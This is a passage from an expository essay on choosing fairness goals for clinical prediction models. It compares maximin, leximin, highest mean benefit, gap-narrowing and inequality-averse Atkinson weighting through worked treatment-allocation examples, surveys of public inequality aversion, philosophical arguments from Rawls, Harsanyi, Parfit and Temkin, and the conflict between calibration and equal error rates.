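Most real adjustments narrow a gap without closing it, and the proof doesn't cover them because its last step requires every group to have the same error under E. If a gap remains, the better-served group may have a lower error under E than under M. Suppose pooled training gives two groups errors of 30% and 10%, a fairness adjustment gives 25% and 12%, and minimax gives 20% and 18%. The adjustment narrows the gap from 20 points to 13, and the second group is better off with it than with minimax. Choosing between the two requires deciding whether lowering the first group's error by five points justifies raising the second group's by six.

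With two groups, the guarantee holds again if the adjusted model has a smaller gap than the minimax model and the same group stays worse off. In the example, the larger error can't be below 20%, so with a gap under two points the smaller error must be above 18%. With three groups, the guarantee can fail even under these conditions. If minimax gives errors of 20%, 20% and 10%, a model with errors of 21%, 13% and 13% has a smaller gap and lowers the second group's error from 20% to 13%.

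### Ties between more than two groups

When there are three or more groups, many models can have the same minimax error but very different errors for the remaining groups. *Minimax Group Fairness* breaks the tie by choosing the one with the lowest overall error. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, use leximin instead, arguing that concern for badly served groups should extend beyond the worst-off one.

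Leximin is unstable when analysts only have estimates of the errors. An example adapted from Diana and colleagues has three groups and two models:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second model | 50.2% | 0% | 50% |
| Each model for a random half of patients | 50.1% | 25% | 25% |

Exact leximin selects the first model because its largest error is the lowest available. But if sampling error leads the hospital to believe that 50.1% is the best it can do for the worst-off group, it can use the mixture, which cuts the second-largest error from 50% to 25%. Leximin then holds that error at 25% while minimizing the third-largest, which is now 25% instead of 0%. A mistake of 0.1 percentage points about group 1 therefore raises group 3's error by 25 points and lowers group 2's by the same amount.

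Diana and colleagues therefore propose a definition of approximate leximin that avoids this instability. A hospital comparing a few options probably only needs to decide in advance how small a difference in sNB counts as a tie, then check whether a slightly larger or smaller margin changes the choice.

### When each group can have its own best policy

Equity and the highest mean often conflict less than they seem to. If a hospital can choose each group's policy independently, it can use the policy with the highest sNB in each group. No other choice gives any group a higher sNB, so this one has the highest mean and satisfies maximin and leximin. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest building a combined model this way, using whichever model is most beneficial in each group.

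It may not have the smallest gap, though. Once each group is doing as well as it can, narrowing the gap further requires making at least one group worse off.

Trade-offs between groups arise when something ties their policies together, such as a shared model. If one set of weights has to serve everyone, fitting it more closely to one group's pattern of disease can make it fit another group's less well. Diana and colleagues note that separate models remove this trade-off, but these models require groups that don't overlap, permission to use group membership when making predictions, and enough data from each group.

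The other source of conflict is limited capacity. If a clinic has 800 places, giving one to a patient in one group makes it unavailable to patients in other groups. Good models and plentiful data don't remove this conflict.

### Sharing 800 places

In this example, a population of 10,000 is divided into two groups, and a preventive treatment has t* = 10% and λ = 0.5 in both. The risk estimates are perfectly calibrated. At this threshold, each needless treatment offsets one ninth of the benefit of a true positive, so treating one person at risk p adds 0.5 × [p − (1 − p)/9] to the total benefit, in sNB units.

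| Group | Risk | People | Units gained per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% | 400 | 22.2 |
| A | 40% | 200 | 16.7 |
| A | 20% | 400 | 5.6 |
| B | 15% | 800 | 2.8 |
| A | 5% | 1,400 | −2.8 |
| B | 2% | 6,800 | −4.4 |

Group A has 2,000 people, of whom 11.5% will fall ill without treatment, and group B has 8,000, of whom 5.7% will. With unlimited places, doctors would treat the 1,800 people whose risk is above 10%. With only 800 places, the rules give different answers. All sNBs and gaps below are per 10,000 people:

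| | Places for A | Places for B | sNB of A | sNB of B | sNB of all | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 0 | 0 | 8,850 | 9,430 | 9,314 | 580 |
| Highest mean | 400 | 400 | 9,072 | 9,541 | 9,447 | 469 |
| Maximin | 600 | 200 | 9,128 | 9,486 | 9,414 | 358 |
| Smallest gap, neither group worse off than untreated | 600 | 0 | 9,128 | 9,430 | 9,370 | 302 |
| Smallest gap | 600 | 200, all at 2% risk | 9,128 | 9,419 | 9,361 | 291 |
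| Unlimited places | 600 | 1,200 | 9,128 | 9,569 | 9,481 | 441 |

Filling the places in order of risk gives the highest mean, with treatment for everyone at 50%, everyone at 40%, and half of those at 20%. Maximin moves 200 places from people in B at 50% risk to people in A at 20% risk. If λ is the share of cases that treatment prevents, those 200 places now prevent 20 cases instead of 50. Allowing for needless treatment, A gains 11 units and B loses 44. Because B has four times as many people, A's sNB rises by 56 per 10,000 and B's falls by the same amount.

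This means using a different threshold for each group. Doctors treat people in A whose risk is 10% or higher, while half the people in B with a 50% risk go untreated. A hospital can also stop partway, for example by moving 100 places, which gives A 9,100 and B 9,513, with 9,431 overall. The allocations between the two extremes form a Pareto front, like the one Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues drew for lung cancer screening.

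Maximin alone does not determine who gets the last 200 places. Group A is already at its maximum of 9,128, so every allocation that treats those 600 people gives the worst-off group the same benefit. Leximin gives the remaining places to the people in B who need them most.

The smallest-gap rule gives those places to people in B with a 2% risk, for whom treatment does more harm than good. Ruling out options that leave a group below its untreated level prevents this harm, but then the smallest gap comes from leaving the 200 places empty while 400 people in B have a 50% risk. The rule allows this because group B is no worse off than it was before the clinic opened. Under a stricter baseline, where neither group may fall below its level under the highest mean, no place can move and the gap stays at 469. Anyone who promises to narrow a gap "without making anyone worse off" therefore needs to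 specify the baseline.

Suppose the hospital starts from the maximin allocation and finds money for another 1,000 places. All of them go to B, because everyone in A who would benefit already has treatment. Group B rises from 9,486 to 9,569, A stays at 9,128, and the gap widens from 358 to 441. A hospital that judged itself by the gap would have to call this a worse result, even though nobody has lost anything. Had it started from the highest-mean allocation, the same unlimited capacity would have raised both groups and narrowed the gap from 469 to 441. The change in the gap therefore depends on the starting allocation as well as on the added capacity.

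The smallest-gap rule does more harm when capacity is unlimited. The clinic could close the gap by treating 5,440 people in B at 2% risk and nobody else in that group. Both groups would then have an sNB of 9,128, which is below the population's sNB of 9,314 when nobody is treated.

By contrast, maximin and the highest mean stop conflicting long before capacity is unlimited. With 1,000 places, filling them in order of risk already covers all 600 people in A who would benefit, and beyond that point the two rules choose the same patients.

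In the example, an analyst could also accurately report that inequality fell substantially, fell slightly or did not change, depending on how the gap is measured. Going from no treatment to unlimited places cuts the difference in sNB by about a quarter, from 580 to 441. The ratio of B's sNB to A's falls only from 1.07 to 1.05, and the ratio of the groups' shortfalls from full health stays at 2.02.

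### A scale from the mean to maximin

Few people would want every place to go to A however small the benefit there and however large the loss in B. The Atkinson index, which economists first used for incomes, covers the ground between the highest mean and maximin with a single number ε, the inequality aversion parameter. It turns a set of group benefits into an equally distributed equivalent (EDE):

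EDE = (w₁b₁^(1−ε) + w₂b₂^(1−ε) + …)^(1/(1−ε))

The EDE is the level of benefit that, if every group had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and at ε = 1, where the formula is undefined, it is the weighted geometric mean. As ε grows, low values count for more, and in the limit the EDE equals the lowest benefit, which gives maximin. According to *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial for health economists, the mean minus the EDE is the average health per person that a decision maker would give up for complete equality. For the highest-mean allocation above, the mean is 9,447 and the EDE at ε = 10.95 is 9,424, so the decision maker would give up 23 units per 10,000.

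Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, show how to convert ε into a weight. A small gain for a person in the worse-off group counts as much as a gain (b_high/b_low)^ε times as large for a person in the better-off group. When the 200 places are moved, B loses four units for each unit A gains, so the move is an improvement only if the weight on A is above 4. Halfway through the move, B's sNB is 1.045 times A's, and solving 1.045^ε = 4 gives an ε of about 31. The highest-mean allocation has the higher EDE when ε is below this value, and the maximin allocation does when ε is above it.

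The smallest-gap allocation does not have the highest EDE at any value of ε, because it gives A the same as maximin does and gives B less. Closing a gap at the worse-off group's expense, or without benefiting it, is a different goal from maximizing EDE, even with a very high ε.

The group weights matter as much as ε. Kwon, Squires and Young (2023) gave four socioeconomic groups equal weight regardless of size in *Economic model of community-based falls prevention*. If A and B each had a weight of one half here, both allocations would have a mean of 9,307, and any aversion to inequality would favour the maximin allocation. Equal group weights make each person in A count four times as much as each person in B, even before ε is applied. An analyst who wants people to count equally should weight groups by their population shares.

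The Atkinson index responds to proportional differences between groups, while its usual alternative, the Kolm index, responds to absolute differences. The Kolm index's weight on the worse-off group is e^(α(b_high − b_low)). Because α depends on the unit, researchers must convert a value estimated for years of life before using it for sNB.

### How averse to inequality is the public?

Researchers estimate ε by asking people to choose between health programmes. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) told respondents that the poorest fifth of people could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. Programme A added seven years for the rich and three for the poor. Programme B added three years for the rich and initially eight for the poor, but the gain for the poor shrank over seven questions. The point at which a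 respondent switches from B to A determines their ε. Someone who keeps choosing B as long as it gives the poor more than A does is following maximin.

Other surveys have used much the same method. The York figures come from interviews included in a review, *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019). The United States figures come from *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026).

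| | Groups | Years shown | ε | Weight on the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Poorest and richest fifth | 62 and 74 | 10.95 | 7.0 |
| United States | Poorest and richest fifth | 58 and 72 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Netherlands | Poorest and richest fifth | 62 and 74 | 5.36 | 2.6 |
| York | Unskilled and professional workers | 73 and 78 | 28.9 | 6.8 |

The York figure for ε is nearly three times the English one, but people in York gave a weight of about 7 to a group five years behind, and people in England gave about the same weight to a group 12 years behind. Respondents seem to have a rough idea of how much more the poor should count and to pay little attention to the size of the gap, a possibility Shimamoto and colleagues also raise.

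An Australian survey supports this. Boujaoude, Dalziel and colleagues (2025), in *Aversion to income, ethnic, and geographic related health inequality*, found weights of about 5 for the poorest fifth, 6 for Indigenous people and 4 for people in rural areas. Indigenous people received the largest weight, although their gap in life expectancy was proportionally the smallest.

This makes the numbers hard to use with a prediction model, because the favoured allocation can depend on whether ε or the weights are carried over. Every ε in the table is below 31, although York's comes close, so carrying ε over to the 800 places always favours the highest-mean allocation over maximin's. The English ε implies a weight of only 1.6 on group A, because the two sNBs differ by less than 5%. Carrying over the weights instead favours maximin's allocation for England and the United States, where the weight of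 7 is well above the 4 needed. The Dutch weight of 2.6 still favours the highest mean.

Neither shortcut is quite right, because the surveys asked about health over a whole life, while sNB covers one disease over a few years. It is probably better to take the weight from the groups' lifetime health and apply it to the units the model adds. Suppose A is the poorest fifth of England and B is everyone else. If lifetime health in the fifths is evenly spaced from 62 to 74 years, B averages 69.5, and the English ε gives a weight of about 3.5. That is just below 4, so this choice is too close to settle with survey data. If A and B had similar lifetime health and differed only in this one disease, the weight would be near 1 and the option with the highest mean would clearly be better.

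The health measure can also change the weight a lot. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* reports that an ε of 10 implies weights from 4.79 to 21.69 for the most deprived group in England, depending on how researchers adjust years of life for ill health.

The surveys also have weaknesses. Only 440 of the 965 American respondents gave a consistent set of answers, and 286 of those chose the same programme every time. Some may have strong views, and others may have just clicked through the questions. The Dutch team set stricter tests of comprehension and attention, which removed 629 of 1,101 people, and found fewer extreme answers among those who passed. This may partly explain the lower Dutch estimate. Wording could also matter. McNamara and colleagues found weaker aversion in British studies that did not say which group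 was poor, although the Dutch median was the same with and without that label. In one British postal survey, only 8% of respondents would give a poor patient priority over a rich one. An expert statement from June 2026, *Strengthening Methods and International Evidence on Health Inequality Aversion*, concludes that broad categories of aversion are more robust than point estimates.

Some respondents choose Programme B even when it gives the poor fewer years than Programme A, because it narrows the gap. Their answers have no Atkinson value, since no ε makes a loss for the worst-off group an improvement. These respondents made up 27% of the English sample and 41% of the American one, while only about 4% in each followed maximin. Taken at face value, these figures show far more public support for levelling down than for maximin. But 154 of the 180 in the American survey picked Programme B in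 every question, which an inattentive person might also do.

The value of ε can determine which policy is best. In England, Robson and colleagues compared two ways to spend a fixed budget on reminders for bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone yields 4,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life adjusted for ill health) per 100,000 people, and targeting the most deprived yields 3,850. Targeting is better only if ε is above 8, which is true of the English estimate but not the Dutch one. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* found that the best of several strategies changes between ε values of 5 and 11 when a life year is valued at £30,000, but stays the same when it is valued at £20,000.

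NICE has decided against using such weights. Since May 2025 companies have been able to submit analyses of how a treatment's benefits fall across social groups, but without aversion parameters. NICE doesn't consider the evidence for the weights robust enough, according to a journal letter quoted in Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality* (2025). Instead, NICE's committees look at the benefits for each group and judge whether to be more flexible about cost. The committees had considered two such submissions by July 2026, according to NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026). They accepted that a cervical cancer drug could reduce inequalities, and concluded that a drug for biliary tract cancer would have a negligible effect.

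## Reasons for and against each goal

NICE's committees have to judge for themselves how much a fairer distribution of health is worth. Philosophers have debated this question for decades, but mostly in terms of incomes and how well whole lives go, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to a risk model.

### Rawls's difference principle

Maximin owes much of its standing to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he holds that larger gains for many people cannot justify imposing sacrifices on a few. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they make the least advantaged people as well off as possible. For instance, a surgeon may earn more than a porter if equal pay would cause a shortage of surgeons that left porters worse off too.

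Rawls supports the maximin principle with a thought experiment, the original position, in which people agree on the rules of their society without knowing their own class, wealth or talents. Rawls thinks they would want the worst position to be as good as possible, because any of them might end up in it. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s but reached a different conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that rational people would maximise their expected benefit, because someone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, says that maximin as a fairness standard is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defends the standard without relying on the rule.

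The difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions and to people's prospects over their whole lives. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, note that Rawls's illustrations all compare the average expectations of social classes. A risk model, by contrast, affects one disease over a few years. Harsanyi quotes Rawls as saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell doctors how to treat their patients. Harsanyi calls this a singularly inept defence, because a choice between two patients becomes a choice between hundreds of thousands when a country allocates its medical staff.

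Harsanyi is right that the number of people makes no difference. A better reason for caution is that the group that does worst on one disease may do well in life overall. People in the original position would worry about ending up poor, powerless and ill, but they would have much less reason to worry about being in the group with the lowest sNB for diabetes if its members did well in other ways.

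Part of Rawls's view still applies to a hospital. It supports looking at how well the worst-off group does instead of how far behind it is, and it casts doubt on treating current care as a neutral baseline. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's view that historical advantages should not influence an agreement on basic principles. A rule that no group may fall below its current level protects any such advantages.

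### The levelling-down objection

The best-known argument against reducing gaps for their own sake comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. His *Equality or Priority?* (1995) distinguishes telic egalitarians, who believe that inequality is bad in itself, from deontic egalitarians, who object to inequality only when it involves wrongdoing, such as a public body sharing out goods unequally without a reason.

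The levelling-down objection applies to telic egalitarians, who hold that inequality is bad in itself. On their view, removing inequality is in one way an improvement, however it happens. Parfit imagines a natural disaster that makes the better-off as badly off as everyone else and helps nobody. Telic egalitarians have to accept that this disaster is in one way an improvement. They would have to accept the same about a software fault that made a model miss cancers in its better-served group.

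Most egalitarians answer that they value benefit as well as equality. Parfit gives an example with three outcomes: everyone at 150, half at 199 and half at 200, or half at 101 and half at 200. Most people who value both would rank the second outcome first, because everyone has far more than in the first outcome and the inequality is tiny. They would rank the third last, because its average is only half a point higher than the first outcome's and its inequality is large. Such people can consistently oppose levelling down. But Parfit (2012) says this does not fully answer the objection, because a moral theory can give the right verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

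In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts the implication that Parfit finds implausible. Temkin argues that the objection gets its force from the idea that an outcome cannot be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. Cases about desert lead Temkin to reject this idea. A world where decent people live well and vicious thugs live badly is better with respect to justice than one where everybody lives well, though it is better for nobody. Equality could also make an outcome better in one respect without benefiting anybody, since it is unfair for some people to be worse off through no fault of their own. Temkin thinks equality matters to some extent, but would not blind the sighted to make them equal with the blind, because "Equality is not all that matters."

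Parfit discusses an alternative, the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Levelling down has no appeal on this view because nobody receives a benefit. The Atkinson index works the same way, since its EDE rises whenever any group gains. Temkin replies that people who hold the Priority View also go beyond what is good for individuals, because they give equal benefits different weight.

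Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection by saying that there is a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the people who are worse off.

Neither Parfit nor Temkin wants a hospital to make one group's care worse to match another's, which narrows their disagreement in this setting. They could still disagree about whether to add 1 unit for the worse-off group and 3 for the better-off, or 1 for each. Anyone who holds the Priority View prefers the first option. Someone who cares enough about equality itself could prefer the second, even though it gives the better-off group 2 fewer units and the worse-off group no more.

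### Large losses for tiny gains

Harsanyi objects to maximin mainly because it gives the worst-off absolute priority. In one example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Under maximin, the cancer patient gets the drug, but Harsanyi thinks it is common sense to treat the otherwise healthy patient.

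Group maximin avoids this result if both patients belong to the same group, because the hospital raises the group's sNB most by treating whoever gains most. The problem returns when the patients belong to different groups. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 lung scans left, and group A will have the lowest sNB however the clinic uses them. Everyone at high risk in A already has a place for a scan. The clinic can use the remaining scans for people in A with a 1.6% risk, just above the 1.5% threshold, or for people in B with a 6% risk. With λ = 0.20, as before, the scans would add 0.2 units of benefit in A or 9.1 in B. Maximin requires the clinic to give every scan to A, so B forgoes 45 units for each unit A gains.

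The surveys described earlier found weights of roughly 3 to 7 for the worse-off group, far below 45. Strict maximin therefore looks indefensible here, even to people strongly averse to inequality. The earlier case of the 800 places, where B lost four units for each unit A gained, is much harder to settle.

Harsanyi accepts that such conflicts are special cases and that maximin usually leads to much the same policies as maximising total benefit. He recommends maximin as an approximation in some work on taxes, because it requires fewer comparisons between people. A hospital could also use it as an approximation, with a limit on how much other groups may lose for each unit of benefit the worst-off group gains.

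### Four reasons against levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons why developers should not level down. The first is that it harms people needlessly. Raising recall for one group does not require lowering it for another, so in their lung cancer example Black patients gain nothing when recall falls for white patients.

Their second reason is that levelling down shows unequal concern, which can stigmatise people and weaken solidarity. They draw on American court cases. When a court ordered the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Neither Black nor white residents could then use the pools, but the closure showed that the city had less concern for its Black residents. In another case, a school district kept a student out of an honour society because of her pregnancy,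 marital status and living situation. After she sued and won, the district cancelled the ceremony and left the programme.

The third reason is that levelling down does not improve the position of disadvantaged people, which is the aim of equality law and fairness research. Claimants in equality cases usually want a benefit for themselves and do not ask a court to take it from others. But according to Mittelstadt and colleagues, American courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down because they emphasise equal treatment, while the position under European Union law is more complex.

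Levelling down conflicts with most theories of justice, including those in which the worse-off have priority, everyone should have enough, or equality is one value among several. Only strict egalitarians, who value nothing but equality, would accept it without some further benefit.

The first reason is the most convincing for medicine. The comparison with Jackson is looser because the city acted openly to keep Black residents out, whereas a developer who lowers recall for white patients may be trying to help Black patients, and neither group is likely to find out.

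Mittelstadt and colleagues want developers to level up instead, by accepting more false positives in disadvantaged groups and paying for the follow-up. This raises recall, but it lowers a group's sNB if the extra people flagged have risks below the treatment threshold.

### Two exceptions

Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that the consequences of levelling down can sometimes justify it, such as when it removes an unfair, entrenched advantage, especially over something scarce. For example, many American colleges spend far more on prestigious men's sports than on the equivalent women's teams. They could not afford to spend that much on everyone, so fairness may require cutting the men's budgets.

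Treatment places are scarce in a way that accuracy is not. A waiting-list score might, for example, award points for never missing an appointment, which is easier for people with cars and paid leave. Dropping those points would reduce well-off patients' access and free places for others. Strictly speaking, this is redistribution, since another group gains. The clinic's managers would have to make this decision, because fairness software usually cannot. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, a model has no information about how much of a resource is available.

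The other exception is levelling down to press for reform. Same-sex couples wanted to marry in Benton County, Oregon, but the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether its marriage law was valid. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that gay and lesbian people saw the suspension as a step towards equality. They suggest that developers could similarly reduce a model's performance for an advantaged group, so that companies could not use it until it worked well for everyone.

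This would be a bad way to apply pressure in a hospital because it would mean missing illness in patients who had not agreed to take part. Refusing to buy the model, or publishing its results for each group, would put pressure on the developer without making a working model worse. Refusal would still deny patients a benefit if the model would help every group, as the diabetes model in the earlier example did. The suspension in Benton County was also public, temporary and welcome to the people it was supposed to help, while a hidden change to a model in daily use would be none of these.

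### Individuals and groups

Hertweck and colleagues argue that comparing group averages can't show whether a distribution is just, because most theories of justice concern individuals. In their view, no real system gives every individual what an ideal of justice requires, and group criteria are a way to check whether the shortfalls fall more heavily on some groups. They call such a pattern a structural injustice.

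In one of their examples, a teacher marks students who all deserve a B, but gives a B to everyone in a large group and a C to everyone in a small group. Few students get the wrong mark, but comparing the groups shows the bias. In another example, a bank clerk decides loans by tossing a coin. The groups do equally well, but the clerk refuses many people who could repay.

For maximin, Hertweck and colleagues suggest first looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals in the population, because any single person could be an outlier. The second step is to look for signs of structural injustice, which they illustrate with six workers who earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. In one version, members of two groups alternate up the scale, and in the other, one group has the three lowest wages. Maximin and leximin rank these versions equally, but only the second suggests structural injustice.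 One could check for this by testing whether each group is equally likely to be among the worst-off 5%, or whether the worst-off 5% within each group do equally well.

Some authors reject the usual method of maximising the average benefit of the worst-off group because it ignores the worst-off individuals if they belong to a group that does well on average.

In the allocation of the 800 places, the worst-off individuals are the people in B with a 50% risk, if we look only at expected health for that one disease. Their expected score is 0.50 without treatment and 0.72 with it. Group maximin moves 200 places from them to people in A with a 20% risk, who would score 0.80 even without treatment. Individual maximin keeps those places with the people in B, so it agrees with the highest-mean allocation.

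One could reply that Rawls also compared groups, as Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge, but his groups differ in their overall life prospects. Group maximin is therefore easiest to defend if A is also disadvantaged more generally. In that case, a person in A with a 20% risk may well be worse off overall than a person in B with a 50% risk. If the groups differ only in this disease, it is hard to see why being in A should matter more than having a much higher risk.

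Another reply is that the single worst-off individual can't show which model is better, because any imperfect model leaves somebody ill and untreated, with a score of 0. The average score of the worst-off 5% is more informative. In the diabetes example, an untreated case scores 0, a treated case 0.58 on average and a needless referral 0.90. The worst-off 5% average 0.23 in group 1 and 0.63 in group 2. Group 1 is also worse off by sNB, so the choice of method makes no difference in this example.

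The alternative checks also share a weakness with other gap measures. Hertweck and colleagues concede that a hospital could make the worst-off 5% of each group equal by making them all worse off. They suggest it could instead set a minimum for these patients in every group, an idea they adapt from Mittelstadt and colleagues.

### When every group gains but the gap grows

A model that adds 1 unit of benefit for the worse-off group and 3 for the better-off group is an improvement under maximin, but people may still have good reasons to dislike the wider gap.

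Some reasons for reducing gaps concern the effects of inequality. Parfit mentions conflict, envy and the power that some people gain over others. In health care, a community that sees others benefit more may lose trust in a screening programme and stop attending, which would reduce the community's benefit later.

Another reason is that public bodies should not favour some groups over others. Parfit describes a view on which equal shares of publicly owned goods are the default and anyone who departs from them needs a reason. A difference in prevalence can be such a reason, because a group with more disease has more to gain. A smaller gain is harder to justify when it arises because the developers had little data on the group.

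A gap can also be a warning sign. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equality measures as a diagnostic tool and object only to using them to select a model. Matos and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether to aim for equal results or for a minimum acceptable performance in every group. They add that equal performance preserves the status quo in health care, because performance is measured on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are correct.

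Parfit tests whether someone objects to inequality itself by describing two populations, one much better off than the other, that do not know of each other's existence. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with this probably objects to the effects of inequality or to how it arises. A health service can investigate both directly, for instance by tracking attendance or by checking how many patients from each group were in the development data.

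These are reasons to keep looking for an option that gives the worse-off group more, but they justify refusing the 1 unit only if the effects on trust are large enough to cancel it.

### When the worst-off group is socially advantaged

Melanoma is much more common in people with pale skin. White patients could therefore have the lowest sNB under a melanoma model, even in a country where they are richer than other groups and have better access to care. Applying maximin to melanoma alone would then give them priority.

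Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, to people who are worse off now, or to the most urgent needs. He imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally affects the rich and paying for sports grounds or seaside holidays for the same number of poor people. The treatment brings so little relief that everyone involved would prefer a holiday. Parfit does not think choosing the treatment is absurd, but he says it is in no way egalitarian, because it gives a smaller benefit to people who are better off. Harsanyi warns against discounting people's needs merely because they are rich or otherwise healthy.

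Maximizing mean benefit seems a better goal than maximin in the melanoma case. White patients would still receive most of the treatment because they have most of the disease, but a unit of benefit would count equally in every group. If the model often missed melanomas on dark skin, developers should still correct that, even though those patients are in the group with the higher sNB.

### Questions to answer before choosing a goal

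A health service should answer these questions before it compares models, so that nobody can pick the goal that favours a preferred model.

- Is the group with the lowest benefit also disadvantaged in other ways? If so, extra priority is much easier to defend. If not, the highest mean is probably the better goal.
- Does helping one group cost another anything? If not, maximin and the highest mean agree.
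- How much may other groups lose for each unit that the worst-off group gains? Strict maximin sets no limit, so the service should set one in advance.
- Would any group end up below an agreed baseline, and would anyone benefit from its loss? If nobody would, the service should normally reject the option.
- Why do the groups differ? Poor data on a group calls for better data, while low attendance calls for better invitations.
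- Who does badly within the groups that do well on average? A rule based only on group averages will overlook these people.
- What do the groups themselves think? Hertweck and colleagues consider it unreasonable to impose a fairness rule that may leave every group worse off, especially if the groups reject it.

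## How the goals relate to fairness criteria for classifiers

Most fairness audits of prediction models compare selection rates, recall or false positive rates between groups, without calculating how much each group benefits. Auditors treat a large difference in these rates as a fault to correct, but correcting it may help, harm or not affect the worst-off group, depending on why the rates differ.

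### One threshold, different rates

Start with a group whose risk estimates are well calibrated. Treating one more person, whose risk is r, changes the group's total benefit by

λ × [r − (1 − r) × t*/(1 − t*)] = λ × (r − t*)/(1 − t*)

This is positive if r is above the treatment threshold t* and negative if r is below it. Doctors who treat everyone above t* and nobody below it therefore give the group the highest sNB these risk estimates allow. The formula does not include the group's prevalence or its spread of risks, so if treatment has the same benefits and harms in every group, the same threshold is best for every group. If there are also enough places, using that threshold satisfies both maximin and the highest-mean rule. Pfohl and colleagues make this argument for calibrated models and confirm it in a simulation.

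If the estimates are miscalibrated, doctors have to move the cut-off to the predicted risk at which the observed risk equals t*. Suppose t* is 10% and a model overestimates risk in one group, so that only 10% of people with a predicted risk of 15% fall ill. The right cut-off for that group is then a predicted risk of 15%, which corresponds to the same real risk as a 10% cut-off in a group with calibrated estimates.

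Even with perfect calibration, a single threshold usually gives groups different selection and error rates. Groups A and B, from the example of the 800 treatment places, show this when places are unlimited and doctors treat everyone above 10% risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence without treatment | 11.5% | 5.7% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 15% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 12% |
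| Treated people who would have fallen ill | 27% | 27% |
| sNB per 10,000 | 9,128 | 9,569 |

No other threshold would leave either group better off, but this one violates two common fairness criteria. Doctors treat people in A at twice the rate of people in B, which violates demographic parity. Healthy people in A are also twice as likely as healthy people in B to get treatment they don't need, which violates equalised odds.

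A group's error rate is an average over many people, most of them far from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is spread through the group as well as on where the threshold lies. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this the problem of infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They warn that forcing error rates to match across groups often means overstating risk for some people in one group and understating it for some in another, which can harm people in every group.

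*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which studies the detention of defendants, finds that the conflict typically persists even when groups have the same overall risk. This can happen because risk is distributed differently within each group. For example, two more groups, C and D, could each have a prevalence of 10%. In C, half the people have a 15% risk and half have a 5% risk. In D, a tenth have a 55% risk and the rest have a 5% risk. A threshold of 10% selects half of C and a tenth of D. Recall is 75% in C and 55% in D, and the false positive rate is 47% in C and 5% in D.

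### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to be arrested again. Critics argued in a widely publicised analysis that COMPAS was biased against African-American defendants because it was more likely to wrongly rate them as high-risk. Researchers replied that its estimates were equally well calibrated for African-American and white defendants.

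Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a tool can meet three fairness conditions together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal prevalence. The conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score in each group for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in each group for people who do not.

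A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average predicted risk of the people in a group who fall ill, and y the average for those who stay healthy. If the model is calibrated, the predicted risks in the group add up to the number of people who fall ill, so

πx + (1 − π)y = π, which gives y = (1 − x) × π/(1 − π)

If two groups have the same x and y but different prevalences, the equation can hold in both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. In group A, x is 22% and y is 10%. In group B, x is 26% and y is 4%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal in the two groups.

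A similar identity, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits to Chouldechova, applies to yes-or-no flags. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who will fall ill. Then

false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × recall

A and B both have a PPV of 27% and a recall of 70%, so their false positive rates can differ only through the first term. This term is 0.130 for A and 0.060 for B, so healthy people in A get needless treatment about twice as often as those in B.

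PPV and the false positive rate measure different things, though people may confuse them because both concern false positives. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the difference with the share of people in jail who are innocent, which corresponds to one minus PPV, and the share of innocent people who are in jail, which corresponds to the false positive rate. In the medical example, 73% of treated people are healthy in both groups, so PPV is 27% in both, but doctors treat 25% of the healthy people in A and 12% of those in B.

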